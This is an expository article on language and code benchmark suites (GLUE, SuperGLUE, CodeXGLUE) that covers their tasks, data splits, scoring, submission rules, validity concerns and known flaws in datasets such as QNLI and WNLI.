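# Benchmark suites for language and code tasks: what GLUE, CodeXGLUE and their successors standardise, and where their scores mislead

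## What a benchmark suite is and why researchers share one

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks, each with its own data and scoring rule, whose results researchers report together to compare models. A model here is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. *GLUE*, or General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), made the format popular for language with nine tasks on English sentences. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) did the same for programming with ten tasks, such as finding defects in code. A team with a new model runs it on the suite's test questions and receives a score, which determines the model's place on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score.

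### Why scores from separate papers did not compare

Researchers tested language models long before 2018, but they often used different tests. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) reported that each group working on sentence representations, which are lists of numbers that stand for a sentence's meaning, had its own evaluation program, text preparation and training settings. Many of the datasets were small, so a minor difference in set-up could change the results a great deal. Someone comparing two papers could not tell whether the higher score came from the better model.

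Machine translation had this trouble even though nearly everyone used one metric, BLEU, which scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference. A program must split the text into tokens (words, punctuation marks or pieces of words) before counting these sequences, and research groups split it differently. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that scores differed by up to 1.8 points between commonly used settings. According to *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), nearly 40% of translation papers from 2019 and 2020 still compared their results with scores from other papers, often with no clear sign that the scores were comparable.

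Research on code was worse off because it had few standard datasets. In *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, LeClair and McMillan (2019) looked at programs that describe a piece of Java code in one sentence. Two groups, including their own, had adapted the same earlier model to Java. One reported a BLEU score of 6.3 and the other 25.3. The groups had used datasets of 2.1 million and 69,708 examples and had treated rare words differently.

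LeClair and McMillan then isolated one such choice by changing only how they split the data into training and test sets. When they kept all of a software project's functions in the same set, the model averaged 17.41 BLEU over four random splits. When they let functions from one project fall into both sets, it averaged 23.02. Programmers reuse words and patterns within a project, so the second method made the test easier. A paper that reported only the higher score would have made the same model look about a third better.

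Speech recognition had faced a similar problem in the 1980s. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build shared speech datasets and graded projects by their results on them. Funding agencies had grown wary of AI research that promised more than it delivered, and a common test let them see progress for themselves. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year but were soon testing themselves every hour. The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) lists its elements: public training data, competitors who all work on the same prediction problem, and a referee who scores their entries.

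### The parts of a benchmark

A **task** is a problem stated as inputs and required outputs. In natural language inference (NLI), the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Raji and colleagues point out that researchers can define a task in words or by a set of examples, and that in machine learning they usually use examples. Any oddity in the examples then becomes part of the task.

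Those examples make up the **dataset**. Each pairs an input with its correct answer, the label. Organisers usually divide a dataset into three parts. A model's builders train it on the **training set**, use the **development set** to compare versions and choose settings, and use the **test set** only for the final score. If they picked the version with the best test score, they would be picking partly for luck.

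Fixing the division is a large part of what a suite's organisers contribute. CodeXGLUE includes a dataset of 27,318 C functions labelled for security flaws. The dataset came without an official division, so Lu and colleagues shuffled it and split it 80/10/10 for later teams to use. Some organisers also keep the test answers private. In GLUE, a team runs its model on the test inputs and uploads the predictions to a website that scores them. According to Barocas and colleagues, the Netflix Prize, a 2006–2009 contest to predict film ratings, used half of its secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. Three years of tuning against the visible ranking therefore could not by itself decide the prize.

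The **metric** turns a model's answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the percentage of test items the model gets right. A **baseline** is the score of a simple or established method, which organisers publish so that researchers can try to improve on it. The **leaderboard** ranks models by score.

Suppose a suite has three tasks, and one of them is NLI with 1,000 test items. One item has the premise "The night ferry had no free seats, so Mara stood on deck" and the hypothesis "Mara had a seat on the ferry". The model assigns a probability of 0.07 to entailment, 0.81 to contradiction and 0.12 to neither. The scoring program takes the most probable answer, contradiction, and counts the item as correct because that answer matches the label. The model gets 860 of the 1,000 items right, so its accuracy is 86.0. It scores 71.0 and 62.0 on the other two tasks. The suite reports the macro-average,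 a mean in which every task counts equally, which is (86.0 + 71.0 + 62.0) / 3 = 73.0. The organisers' baseline scored 64.5 and the previous leader 72.6, so the new model goes to the top of the table.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most of the models on these leaderboards learn in stages. In **pretraining**, a model learns from a very large body of unlabelled text to predict words that are missing or that come next. In **fine-tuning**, its builders train it further on labelled examples of one task until it reliably produces that task's labels. In **prompting**, a user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model answers it without further training. GLUE appeared just as pretraining followed by fine-tuning was becoming the dominant method. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the strongest GLUE baseline with neither multitask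 learning nor pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 80.2 for Google's BERT.

Researchers trained a GLUE-era model on each task before testing it. For the largest natural language inference dataset in the suite, that meant 393,000 labelled examples, produced in the same way as the test items and reflecting the same writers' habits. The model's score therefore shows how well a pretrained model can learn that dataset. Testers usually only prompt a current model, so its score shows how well it carries out a described task without that training, and the score can shift with the wording of the prompt. Its pretraining text may also have contained the test questions, which nobody can rule out without access to that text. An accuracy of 90% from 2019 and one from 2026 thus measure different things, even when the test items are identical.

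### Generalisation: what a score estimates

Researchers use the 1,000 test items to estimate **generalisation**, the model's performance on new examples. It matters a good deal how new those examples are.

Take first new examples of the same kind, which come from the same source by the same procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistics. Let f be the model, let (xᵢ, yᵢ) be the input and label of test item i, and let ℓ be the penalty for a wrong answer. A test on n items yields the empirical error:

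R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over everything the source could produce. The empirical error is a sound estimate of it if the test items played no part in making the model, are independent draws from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. In the invented example, a score of 86.0 on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1000), or about 1.1 points, so the accuracy on fresh items of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 88. The new model's lead over the old one was 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error.

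The formula gives no assurance about new examples from a different source, such as another genre of writing or another software project. GLUE has one direct check of this, since its largest NLI dataset has a "matched" test section, with genres that also occur in the training data, and a "mismatched" section, with genres that do not. LeClair and McMillan's two divisions differ in much the same way, with 23.02 the score for new functions from familiar projects and 17.41 the score for functions from unfamiliar ones. They regard the higher score as inflated for general use, but grant that a tool inside a programmer's editor can see the rest of the project, so a test of such a tool could fairly include earlier code from it. The right score therefore depends on where the model will be used.

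### Construct validity: what ability a score reflects

Even if a model generalises perfectly to new items of the same kind, it may be unclear what ability those items test. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for traits that no one can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity concerns whether those matches support a claim about reasoning.

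Some disciplines keep content and criterion validity separate from construct validity, while others count them as parts of it (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019, *Measurement and Fairness*). Bean and colleagues take the second, broader view, which gives four kinds of evidence that matter for benchmarks.

*Content validity* is the extent to which test items cover all the important aspects of an ability. Raji and colleagues criticise GLUE on this ground. They argue that tasks meant to represent language understanding in general should be chosen systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves, and that GLUE's tasks look like whatever was easily available. Wang and colleagues had said they reused existing datasets because researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. That agreement is a good reason to expect people to use the suite, but weak evidence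 that it covers language understanding. The objection applies more to the claim that GLUE measures general understanding than to its use for comparing models, and Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful.

*Convergent validity* means that scores agree with those from other sound tests of the same ability. Agreement alone can mislead, because two tests with the same flaw will also agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of systems that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Two systems that both treat arrests as crimes would probably produce similar scores.

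A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores do not correlate with things unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite mathematics tests that failed in this respect. Results correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in a model's training data, although skill at arithmetic should not depend on how common a number is.

*Criterion validity* is how well a test's scores correlate with something outside testing. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how psychologists check a new depression test against a known outside sign such as negative mood. For a code benchmark, a natural criterion would be whether working programmers keep the code that high-scoring models write.

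Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. On their account, a single result can strongly support the claim that model A beats model B on this dataset but give very little support to the claim that model A understands English.

### From SentEval to tests that run code

SentEval, released in March 2018, fixed the tasks, scripts and training settings, but only for models that turn each sentence into a single list of numbers. Three months later, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced decaNLP, which recast ten tasks, including translation and summarisation, as question answering and added the ten results into a score from 0 to 1,000. GLUE, from the same year, accepted any method that could produce answers to its nine tasks. Wang and colleagues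 listed GLUE's leaderboard as an advantage over decaNLP, although McCann and colleagues had announced one too. The clearer difference was in ambition, since a decaNLP entrant had to fit all of language processing into one question-answering format, while a GLUE entrant could keep using methods much like those already in use for each task.

By July 2019 the best GLUE score had passed the organisers' estimate of human performance, and the GLUE team replaced the suite with SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks. CodeXGLUE followed in 2021. Its paper cited GLUE's effect on language research and said that models pretrained on code still had no suite covering a wide range of tasks. CodeXGLUE scores generated code mainly by its resemblance to a reference answer. Two later benchmarks run the code instead. HumanEval, which OpenAI released a few months after CodeXGLUE, has models write short Python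 functions and checks each one with tests. SWE-bench, from 2023, has models repair real software projects and runs each project's own tests on the result.

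## What GLUE and SuperGLUE fix in place

Every team on the GLUE leaderboard answered the same test questions, and the same program graded the answers. Teams decided almost everything else themselves. SuperGLUE's organisers kept this arrangement but chose harder tasks and added some rules.

### GLUE's nine tasks

In CoLA and SST-2, a model judges a single sentence. In MRPC, STS-B and QQP, it compares the meanings of two sentences. The other four tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The sizes below are counts from the data Wang and colleagues released.

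| Task | Input | Output | Training examples | Test examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | One sentence | Acceptable English or not | 8,551 | 1,063 | Books and articles on linguistics |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | One sentence or phrase | Positive or negative | 67,349 | 1,821 | Film reviews |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Two sentences | Same meaning or not | 3,668 | 1,725 | Online news |
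| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Two sentences | Similarity from 0 to 5 | 5,749 | 1,379 | Headlines, captions, NLI data |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Two questions | Same meaning or not | 363,846 | 390,965 | The question-and-answer site Quora |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 392,702 | 19,643 | Ten genres of American English |
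| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Question and sentence | Sentence contains the answer or not | 104,743 | 5,463 | Wikipedia |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment or not | 2,490 | 3,000 | News and Wikipedia |
| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | A text with an ambiguous pronoun, and a sentence that replaces the pronoun | Entailment or not | 635 | 146 | Handwritten puzzles; fiction for the test set |

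MNLI has more than 600 times as many training examples as WNLI, yet the two count equally in the overall score.

CoLA's sentences come from 23 linguistics publications, whose authors use acceptable and unacceptable examples to support their arguments. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) gives the pair "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", of which only the first is acceptable. The label is usually the original author's judgment. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that break only rules taught in school, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, because native speakers do not pick up those rules naturally.

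Wang and colleagues built three of the inference tasks, including QNLI and RTE, by converting older datasets. For QNLI, they took questions that people had written about Wikipedia paragraphs for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph. They chose cases in which a wrong sentence resembled the question more than the right one did, or nearly as much, so that a model could not succeed by counting shared words. For RTE, they merged the data from four textual entailment competitions and reduced the labels to two.

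WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. In one puzzle, someone pushes a pin into a carrot and removes it, after which "it had a hole". The model decides whether this text entails a second sentence, "The carrot had a hole". In the original challenge, a system chooses between the carrot and the pin, whereas in WNLI it judges each candidate separately. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a WNLI score does not correspond systematically to a score on the original challenge.

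### Natural language inference and MNLI's two test sections

Williams, Nangia and Bowman made MNLI (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017) by showing crowd workers premises from existing texts. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, respectively.

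In the finished MNLI data, "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy, but the premise gives no reason for the diet. One of the four people who checked this pair still chose entailment. The instructions told workers to use their knowledge of the world, so entailment in MNLI is looser than entailment in logic.

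Four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. All five agreed on 58.2% of the pairs. No label got three votes for 1.8% of the pairs, and standard evaluations leave those pairs out.

MNLI's premises come from ten genres, but the training set covers only five: fiction, government documents, travel guides, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine *Slate*. The **matched** test section uses the same five genres. The **mismatched** section uses the other five, which include fundraising letters, face-to-face conversation and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Williams and colleagues divided the genres this way because nearly all successful applications of learned language models had used training data that closely resembled the test data.

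Williams and colleagues' strongest baseline scored 72.3% on the matched section and 72.1% on the mismatched one. But a change of genre is a mild test, because the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres under similar instructions. They also tested this model on SNLI, an older NLI dataset with image captions as premises. The model scored 60.7%, while the same design trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. A small gap between MNLI's two sections is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on NLI data from elsewhere.

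CoLA has a similar division, since six of its 23 publications supply no training sentences. GLUE combines the two parts of the test set into one score, so a leaderboard reader cannot see whether a model does worse on sentences from those six publications.

### What the organisers wanted from the design

Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage models that carry knowledge from one task to another. They included several tasks with little training data, expecting this to make a collection of separately trained models uncompetitive. Their baselines gave modest support for this expectation. The best model trained on all the tasks together averaged 70.0, compared with 66.5 for the best set of separately trained models, but joint training lowered the average for some designs.

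Liu, He and colleagues (2019) provided better evidence in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*. They took Google's pretrained model BERT, trained it further on all GLUE tasks at once and then fine-tuned it for each task. On the small RTE task, the resulting model scored 81.4, compared with 70.1 for ordinary BERT. On the matched section of MNLI, which has plenty of training data, both scored 86.7. They had also changed the part of the model that produces the answers, so they tested that change without joint training. This version scored 72.0 on RTE's development set, compared with 83.4 for the jointly trained one, so sharing between tasks accounts for most of the gain.

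GLUE has no rules on how models should share knowledge across tasks. Any method that can read one or two sentences and return predictions qualifies, and a team may even enter nine unrelated models, one for each task.

Wang and colleagues reused existing datasets for GLUE, which made it hard to keep the test answers secret. For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, they obtained test answers that the datasets' creators had never published. The other five test sets lack this protection, so a dishonest entrant could look for the answers in earlier releases of the data.

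### How a team submits a model

*RoBERTa* (2019), for example, retrained BERT and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. The model reached the top of the leaderboard in July 2019.

1. The team downloads the training and development sets with their labels, and the test set without them. In the released test files, the number −1 stands in place of each answer.
2. It fine-tunes its model and uses the development set to choose the settings. For its development results, the RoBERTa team tried two batch sizes (the number of examples per training update) and three learning rates (the size of each update) on every task. It searched somewhat more widely for the leaderboard.
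3. It runs the chosen model on the test inputs. RoBERTa's builders combined the predictions of five to seven models per task, a technique known as ensembling.
4. It uploads the predictions to GLUE's website. These include the MNLI model's answers to the diagnostic set, an extra collection of sentence pairs.
5. A grading program returns a score for each task, and the average of these scores determines the rank.

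RoBERTa scored 88.5 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for XLNet, and had the best score on four of the nine tasks. It wasn't trained jointly on all the tasks, but it still relied on transfer between them, because its developers fine-tuned the model on MNLI before fine-tuning it on RTE, STS-B and MRPC.

GLUE limits each user to two submissions a day to keep teams from fitting their models to the hidden answers through repeated attempts, but this still permits 730 submissions a year. SuperGLUE adds a limit of six a month, or 72 a year. In both suites the organisers receive the predictions, not the model, so they largely depend on a team's own account of how it produced them.

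### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes 1,104 NLI examples that don't count toward the average. Wang and colleagues wrote them by taking sentences from news, Wikipedia, academic papers and Reddit, and editing each into a pair that differs in only a few words. They labelled every pair twice, using each sentence once as the premise. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse.

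Each example has tags for the linguistic phenomena it involves. The 33 tags fall into four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. The hummingbird pair has the tags for quantifiers and double negation. Researchers can use the tags to find the phenomena a model handles poorly, which overall accuracy does not show.

The baselines handled words such as "all" fairly well, apparently because the word was often a sufficient clue. They did badly where negation reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "I saw a poodle" entails "I saw a dog", but "I saw no dog" entails "I saw no poodle". The models had learned that swapping a general word for a specific one matters, but they predicted entailment in the wrong direction.

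Wang and colleagues offer the set as a tool for analysis and "not as a benchmark". They picked the examples by hand, so the mix of phenomena does not reflect how often people use each one, and a total score does not predict performance in an application. They recommend comparing different models on the same category. Comparing one model's scores across categories is not meaningful, because the categories may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the model.

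The diagnostic set was informative in 2019 when used this way. By July, the best GLUE average had passed the organisers' estimate of human performance, but the best agreement with the correct labels on the diagnostic set was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Two faults in GLUE's own data

Wang and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that a model could solve the first release of QNLI as an easier task than the one they described. They did not explain the easier task, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it was ranking. In the task as described, a model sees one question and one sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model a question with a list of candidate sentences, exactly one of which contained the answer, and trained it to rank that one highest. This replaces separate yes-or-no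 decisions with a multiple-choice question. Using the same pretrained model, ranking scored 96.1 on the first release's development set, compared with 90.5 for ordinary BERT classification.

The GLUE team withdrew that release on 30 January 2019 and wrote that the new one removed the possibility, but entrants went on ranking. *RoBERTa* describes submissions from mid-2019 that collected candidate answers from the training set, compared them with each other and marked only one as correct. The RoBERTa team did the same for its leaderboard entry, which scored 98.9 on the test set, but acknowledged that ranking "significantly simplifies the task". For a fair comparison with BERT, the team also reported 94.7 on the development set using plain classification. The two scores also differ in that the first came from an ensemble and the second from single models.

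Changing the test set also raised scores a little. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that the larger version of BERT gained 1.6 points on the new QNLI test set and the smaller version 0.5. A reader comparing two QNLI scores from that period therefore has to check which release each team used and whether the team ranked the candidates.

WNLI is flawed because items in its development set often reuse a sentence from the training set with the opposite label. For example, the training set might pair the carrot text with "The carrot had a hole", labelled entailment, while the development set pairs the same text with "The pin had a hole". A model that has memorised the text with its label will answer entailment again and get the second item wrong.

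A model can easily memorise 635 training examples. Two of the GLUE baselines scored 9.9% on the development set, where random guessing would give about 50%. A team that used the development set to choose its settings would tend to reject the models that had memorised the training data most thoroughly, whether or not they did well on the test set.

About 65% of the answers in WNLI's test set are "not entailment", while the training set has equal numbers of both labels. A program that always answers "not entailment" scores 65.1%, and according to Liu and colleagues, no submitted system had beaten that by early 2019. WNLI therefore did not distinguish the leading models until later that year, when researchers reformatted the task, generated extra training data and reached about 90%.

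Many researchers now leave WNLI out. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls this standard practice and gives the flawed development set as the reason. An average without WNLI covers eight tasks, so it is not comparable with the nine-task average on the leaderboard.

### How SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues published an open call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve without specialist knowledge and that a program could score in line with human judgement. Each task also needed public training data, a suitable licence and a fairly simple format. They turned down many medical datasets because researchers need special permission to use them. They also turned down QuAC, a dialogue dataset, because its unusual format might have led teams to design a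 model just for that task.

They then tested BERT and human workers on the remaining candidates. They dropped PAWS-Wiki, a dataset of reworded sentences, because BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. They also dropped a dataset on recognising well-formed search queries because BERT was only about six points behind people.

SuperGLUE included a task only if BERT was well behind people on it, so its scores reflect performance on what BERT did badly in 2019 more than language understanding as a whole. This selection partly explains the gap of nearly 20 points between people and the best baseline at launch.

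The final suite has eight tasks. RTE uses the same data as in GLUE, and WSC is a repaired version of WNLI.

| Task | Input | Output | Training examples | Test examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Passage and question | Yes or no | 9,427 | 3,245 | Google queries, Wikipedia |
| CB (CommitmentBank) | Short text and a clause taken from it | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 250 | 250 | News, fiction, conversation |
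| COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) | Premise and two alternatives | The likelier cause or effect | 400 | 500 | Handwritten, on topics from blogs and an encyclopedia |
| MultiRC | Paragraph, question and possible answers | True or false for each answer | 5,100 answers | 1,800 answers | Seven domains, including news and fiction |
| ReCoRD | News article and a statement with a missing name | The missing name | 101,000 | 10,000 | CNN and the *Daily Mail* |
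| RTE | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment or not | 2,490 | 3,000 | News and Wikipedia |
| WiC (Word-in-Context) | Two texts that share a word | Same sense or not | 6,000 | 1,400 | WordNet, VerbNet, Wiktionary |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Text with a marked pronoun and noun | Whether the pronoun refers to the noun | 554 | 146 | Handwritten puzzles; fiction for the test set |

GLUE's inputs are single sentences or sentence pairs. Several SuperGLUE tasks use whole paragraphs, and some require a model to combine facts from different parts of the text. In one MultiRC story, a girl's friend is too sick to come to her birthday party, but later in the story all five of her friends come. The model must decide whether the sick friend recovered. Other tasks depend on the meaning of a single word in context, as in WiC, where "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards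 across the windows".

In WSC the organisers marked the pronoun and the candidate noun in the text instead of writing a second sentence. They also put each sentence in only one of the training, development and test sets, so models are no longer penalised for memorising sentences as they were in WNLI.

### New rules and software

SuperGLUE's entrants may train on almost any public or private data. They must use the suite's own versions of the task datasets, because other public versions may divide the examples differently and so put test items into the training set. They may not use the unlabelled test inputs to develop a system, or consult the annotated dictionary data that WiC's answers come from. They also may not share information between test examples, which rules out methods that answer one test item by comparing it with others, as ranking did in the first QNLI release. A paper must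 cite the datasets it used before its model can appear on the leaderboard.

The organisers released an optional software toolkit, jiant, with the suite. It runs their baselines and supports models such as BERT and OpenAI's GPT, so a new team does not have to write its own code for every task.

SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's diagnostic set, with contradiction and neutral merged into one label, and adds another called Winogender. Winogender contains pairs of items that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and it measures how often a model gives both the same answer. BERT did so for 97.8% of the pairs, but its accuracy was only 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues insist on reading the two figures together, because a model that always gives one answer would be perfectly consistent. They also say that a good result does not show that a model is free of gender bias, although a poor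 one is clear evidence of it.

### What neither suite standardises

Neither suite limits a model's size, the text used to pretrain it, the computing power or the effort spent on tuning. GLUE's leaderboard can display a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, but this does not affect its rank.

*RoBERTa* shows how much these choices matter. It kept the architecture of the larger BERT model and changed the training procedure, amount of text and training length. The table gives accuracy on the matched section of MNLI's development set. The number of passages is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps, so repeated passages are counted each time.

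| Model | Pretraining text | Passages processed | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 13 GB | About 256 million | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | About 800 million | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | About 800 million | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | About 2.4 billion | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | About 4 billion | 90.2 |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from a better procedure and about three times as many passages, before the builders added much text. Even that version needed 1,024 GPUs for roughly a day. A team with a better architecture but fewer GPUs could easily have ranked below RoBERTa, because the leaderboard compares complete systems and doesn't separate the effect of each idea.

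There is a good case for leaving these things open. Wang and colleagues observe that GLUE's lack of restrictions suited the research of the time. GPT and BERT made their large gains by pretraining on a great deal of text, so a strict limit on outside data would have kept them off the leaderboard. To learn why one model beats another, researchers need a separate experiment that holds the other factors constant, as RoBERTa's builders did for some factors.

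Both suites also contain only English. Other researchers have built counterparts in other languages, such as the Vietnamese suite ViGLUE. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) uses ViGLUE's versions of MNLI and QNLI. *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2024) includes a Nepali CoLA. One of the sentences labelled unacceptable in it is a close translation of an English CoLA item, "The more books I ask to whom he will give, the more he reads". Grammar differs between languages, so a label that is right for the English sentence may be wrong for the translation unless a native speaker checks it.

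## What CodeXGLUE fixes in place

CodeXGLUE, which Microsoft hosts, applies GLUE's plan to code. Unlike English sentences, public code comes with comments, revision histories and translated versions that can serve as labels, and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Lu and colleagues took most of their labels from these materials, but they did not run the code that models generate.

### The ten tasks

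Lu and colleagues justify their choice of tasks with an imagined developer. The developer starts from an open-source project that lacks comments (code summarisation) or has documentation in a foreign language (documentation translation). While writing, the developer wants suggestions for the next word, line or function (code completion and text-to-code generation). The developer searches the web for a sorting algorithm (code search) and finds one in the wrong programming language (code translation). Once the system is finished, the developer has to find and fix faults (defect detection and code repair) and clean up copied passages (clone detection). The tenth task, the cloze test, probes how well a model understands code and is not part of this scenario.

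This rationale is clearer than GLUE's, although the datasets also had to be popular and large enough to train on. Most tasks deal with a single function or a short program. Lu and colleagues include no tasks for writing tests or for finding the part of a project that makes a test fail, but they name both as possible additions.

| Direction | Task | Dataset | Language | Training / development / test examples | Metric |
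|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code to code | Clone detection | BigCloneBench | Java | 901,028 / 415,416 / 415,416 | F1 |
| Code to code | Clone detection | POJ-104 | C, C++ | 32,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 | Mean average precision |
| Code to code | Defect detection | Devign | C | 21,854 / 2,732 / 2,732 | Accuracy |
| Code to code | Cloze test | CT-all (new) | Six languages | 0 / 0 / 176,115 | Accuracy |
| Code to code | Cloze test | CT-max/min (new) | Six languages | 0 / 0 / 2,615 | Accuracy |
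| Code to code | Code completion | PY150 (new line test) | Python | 95,000 / 5,000 / 50,000 files | Accuracy; for lines, exact match and edit similarity |
| Code to code | Code completion | GitHub Java Corpus (new line test) | Java | 12,934 / 7,189 / 8,268 files | As for PY150 |
| Code to code | Code repair | Bugs2Fix | Java | 99,044 / 12,380 / 12,380 | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |
| Code to code | Code translation | CodeTrans (new) | Java, C# | 10,300 / 500 / 1,000 | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |
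| Text to code | Code search | AdvTest (new) | Python | 251,820 / 9,604 / 19,210 | Mean reciprocal rank |
| Text to code | Code search | WebQueryTest (new) | Python | 0 / 0 / 1,046 | F1 |
| Text to code | Text-to-code generation | CONCODE | Java | 100,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |
| Code to text | Code summarisation | CodeSearchNet | Six languages | 908,224 / 44,689 / 52,561 | BLEU |
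| Text to text | Documentation translation | Microsoft Docs (new) | English to and from Chinese, Danish, Latvian and Norwegian | 156,000 / 4,000 / 4,000 | BLEU |

The six languages are Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU for code.

In clone detection, a model decides whether two Java methods do the same thing, or takes one student's program and finds the 499 others that solve the same exercise. In defect detection, it decides whether a C function has a weakness an attacker could exploit. In code completion, it predicts the next token in a file or the rest of an unfinished line. In code repair, it corrects a faulty Java function. In code translation, it rewrites a Java function in C# or the reverse, so that `if (!args.isEmpty())` becomes `if (args.Count > 0)`.

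In code search, a model either ranks functions by how well they match a description or decides whether one function answers a web query. In text-to-code generation, it writes a Java method from a comment and a list of the other members of the class. For example, the official instructions, *Text2Code Generation*, include a comment about incrementing a vector, and the expected answer is `public void inc() { this.add(1); }`. In code summarisation, a model writes the comment for a function. In documentation translation, it translates software manuals.

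In the cloze test, a model fills a gap in a piece of code. The smaller version always offers the same two candidates, `max` and `min`:

```
self._x_min = X.____(axis=0)
self._x_max = X.max(axis=0)
```

The answer is `min`. Lu and colleagues included these items to test whether a model understands what code means, but a model could get this one right by matching `min` to the variable name `_x_min`, without working out what the function does.

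### Reused data and new data

Eight of the 14 datasets come from earlier research: BigCloneBench, POJ-104, Devign, PY150, the GitHub Java Corpus, Bugs2Fix, CONCODE and CodeSearchNet. Lu and colleagues filtered some of them and defined training, development and test sets where these were missing. The other six datasets are new, and so are the line-level code completion tests, which contain 10,000 Python and 3,000 Java items.

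Much of the new data is adapted from existing datasets. The line-completion items are random lines from the test files of PY150 and the GitHub Java Corpus. Both cloze tests and AdvTest use functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public functions and their documentation. AdvTest replaces the names of functions and variables in its development and test sets with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0`, which makes the search much harder. A model must also pick the right function from all 19,210 in the test set, whereas earlier studies used 1,000 candidates.

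CodeSearchNet supplies code for five of the 14 datasets, including WebQueryTest and the summarisation dataset. A quirk in the collection, such as the kind of project it draws from, can therefore affect about a third of the suite. The suite's own baseline models were also pretrained on CodeSearchNet.

### Where the labels come from

Unlike the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for MNLI, most answers in CodeXGLUE are things that programmers had already produced for their own purposes.

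Bugs2Fix is built from changes to Java files in public GitHub activity from March 2011 to October 2017. A change qualified if its message contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". The function before the change is the input, and the function after it is the correct answer. Variable and method names are replaced with standard ones, and pairs that differ by more than 100 edits are dropped. This produced over 120,000 examples without anyone labelling them, but a commit message is only indirect evidence of what a change does. If a programmer corrected a fault and added an unrelated feature to the same function, a model has to reproduce both.

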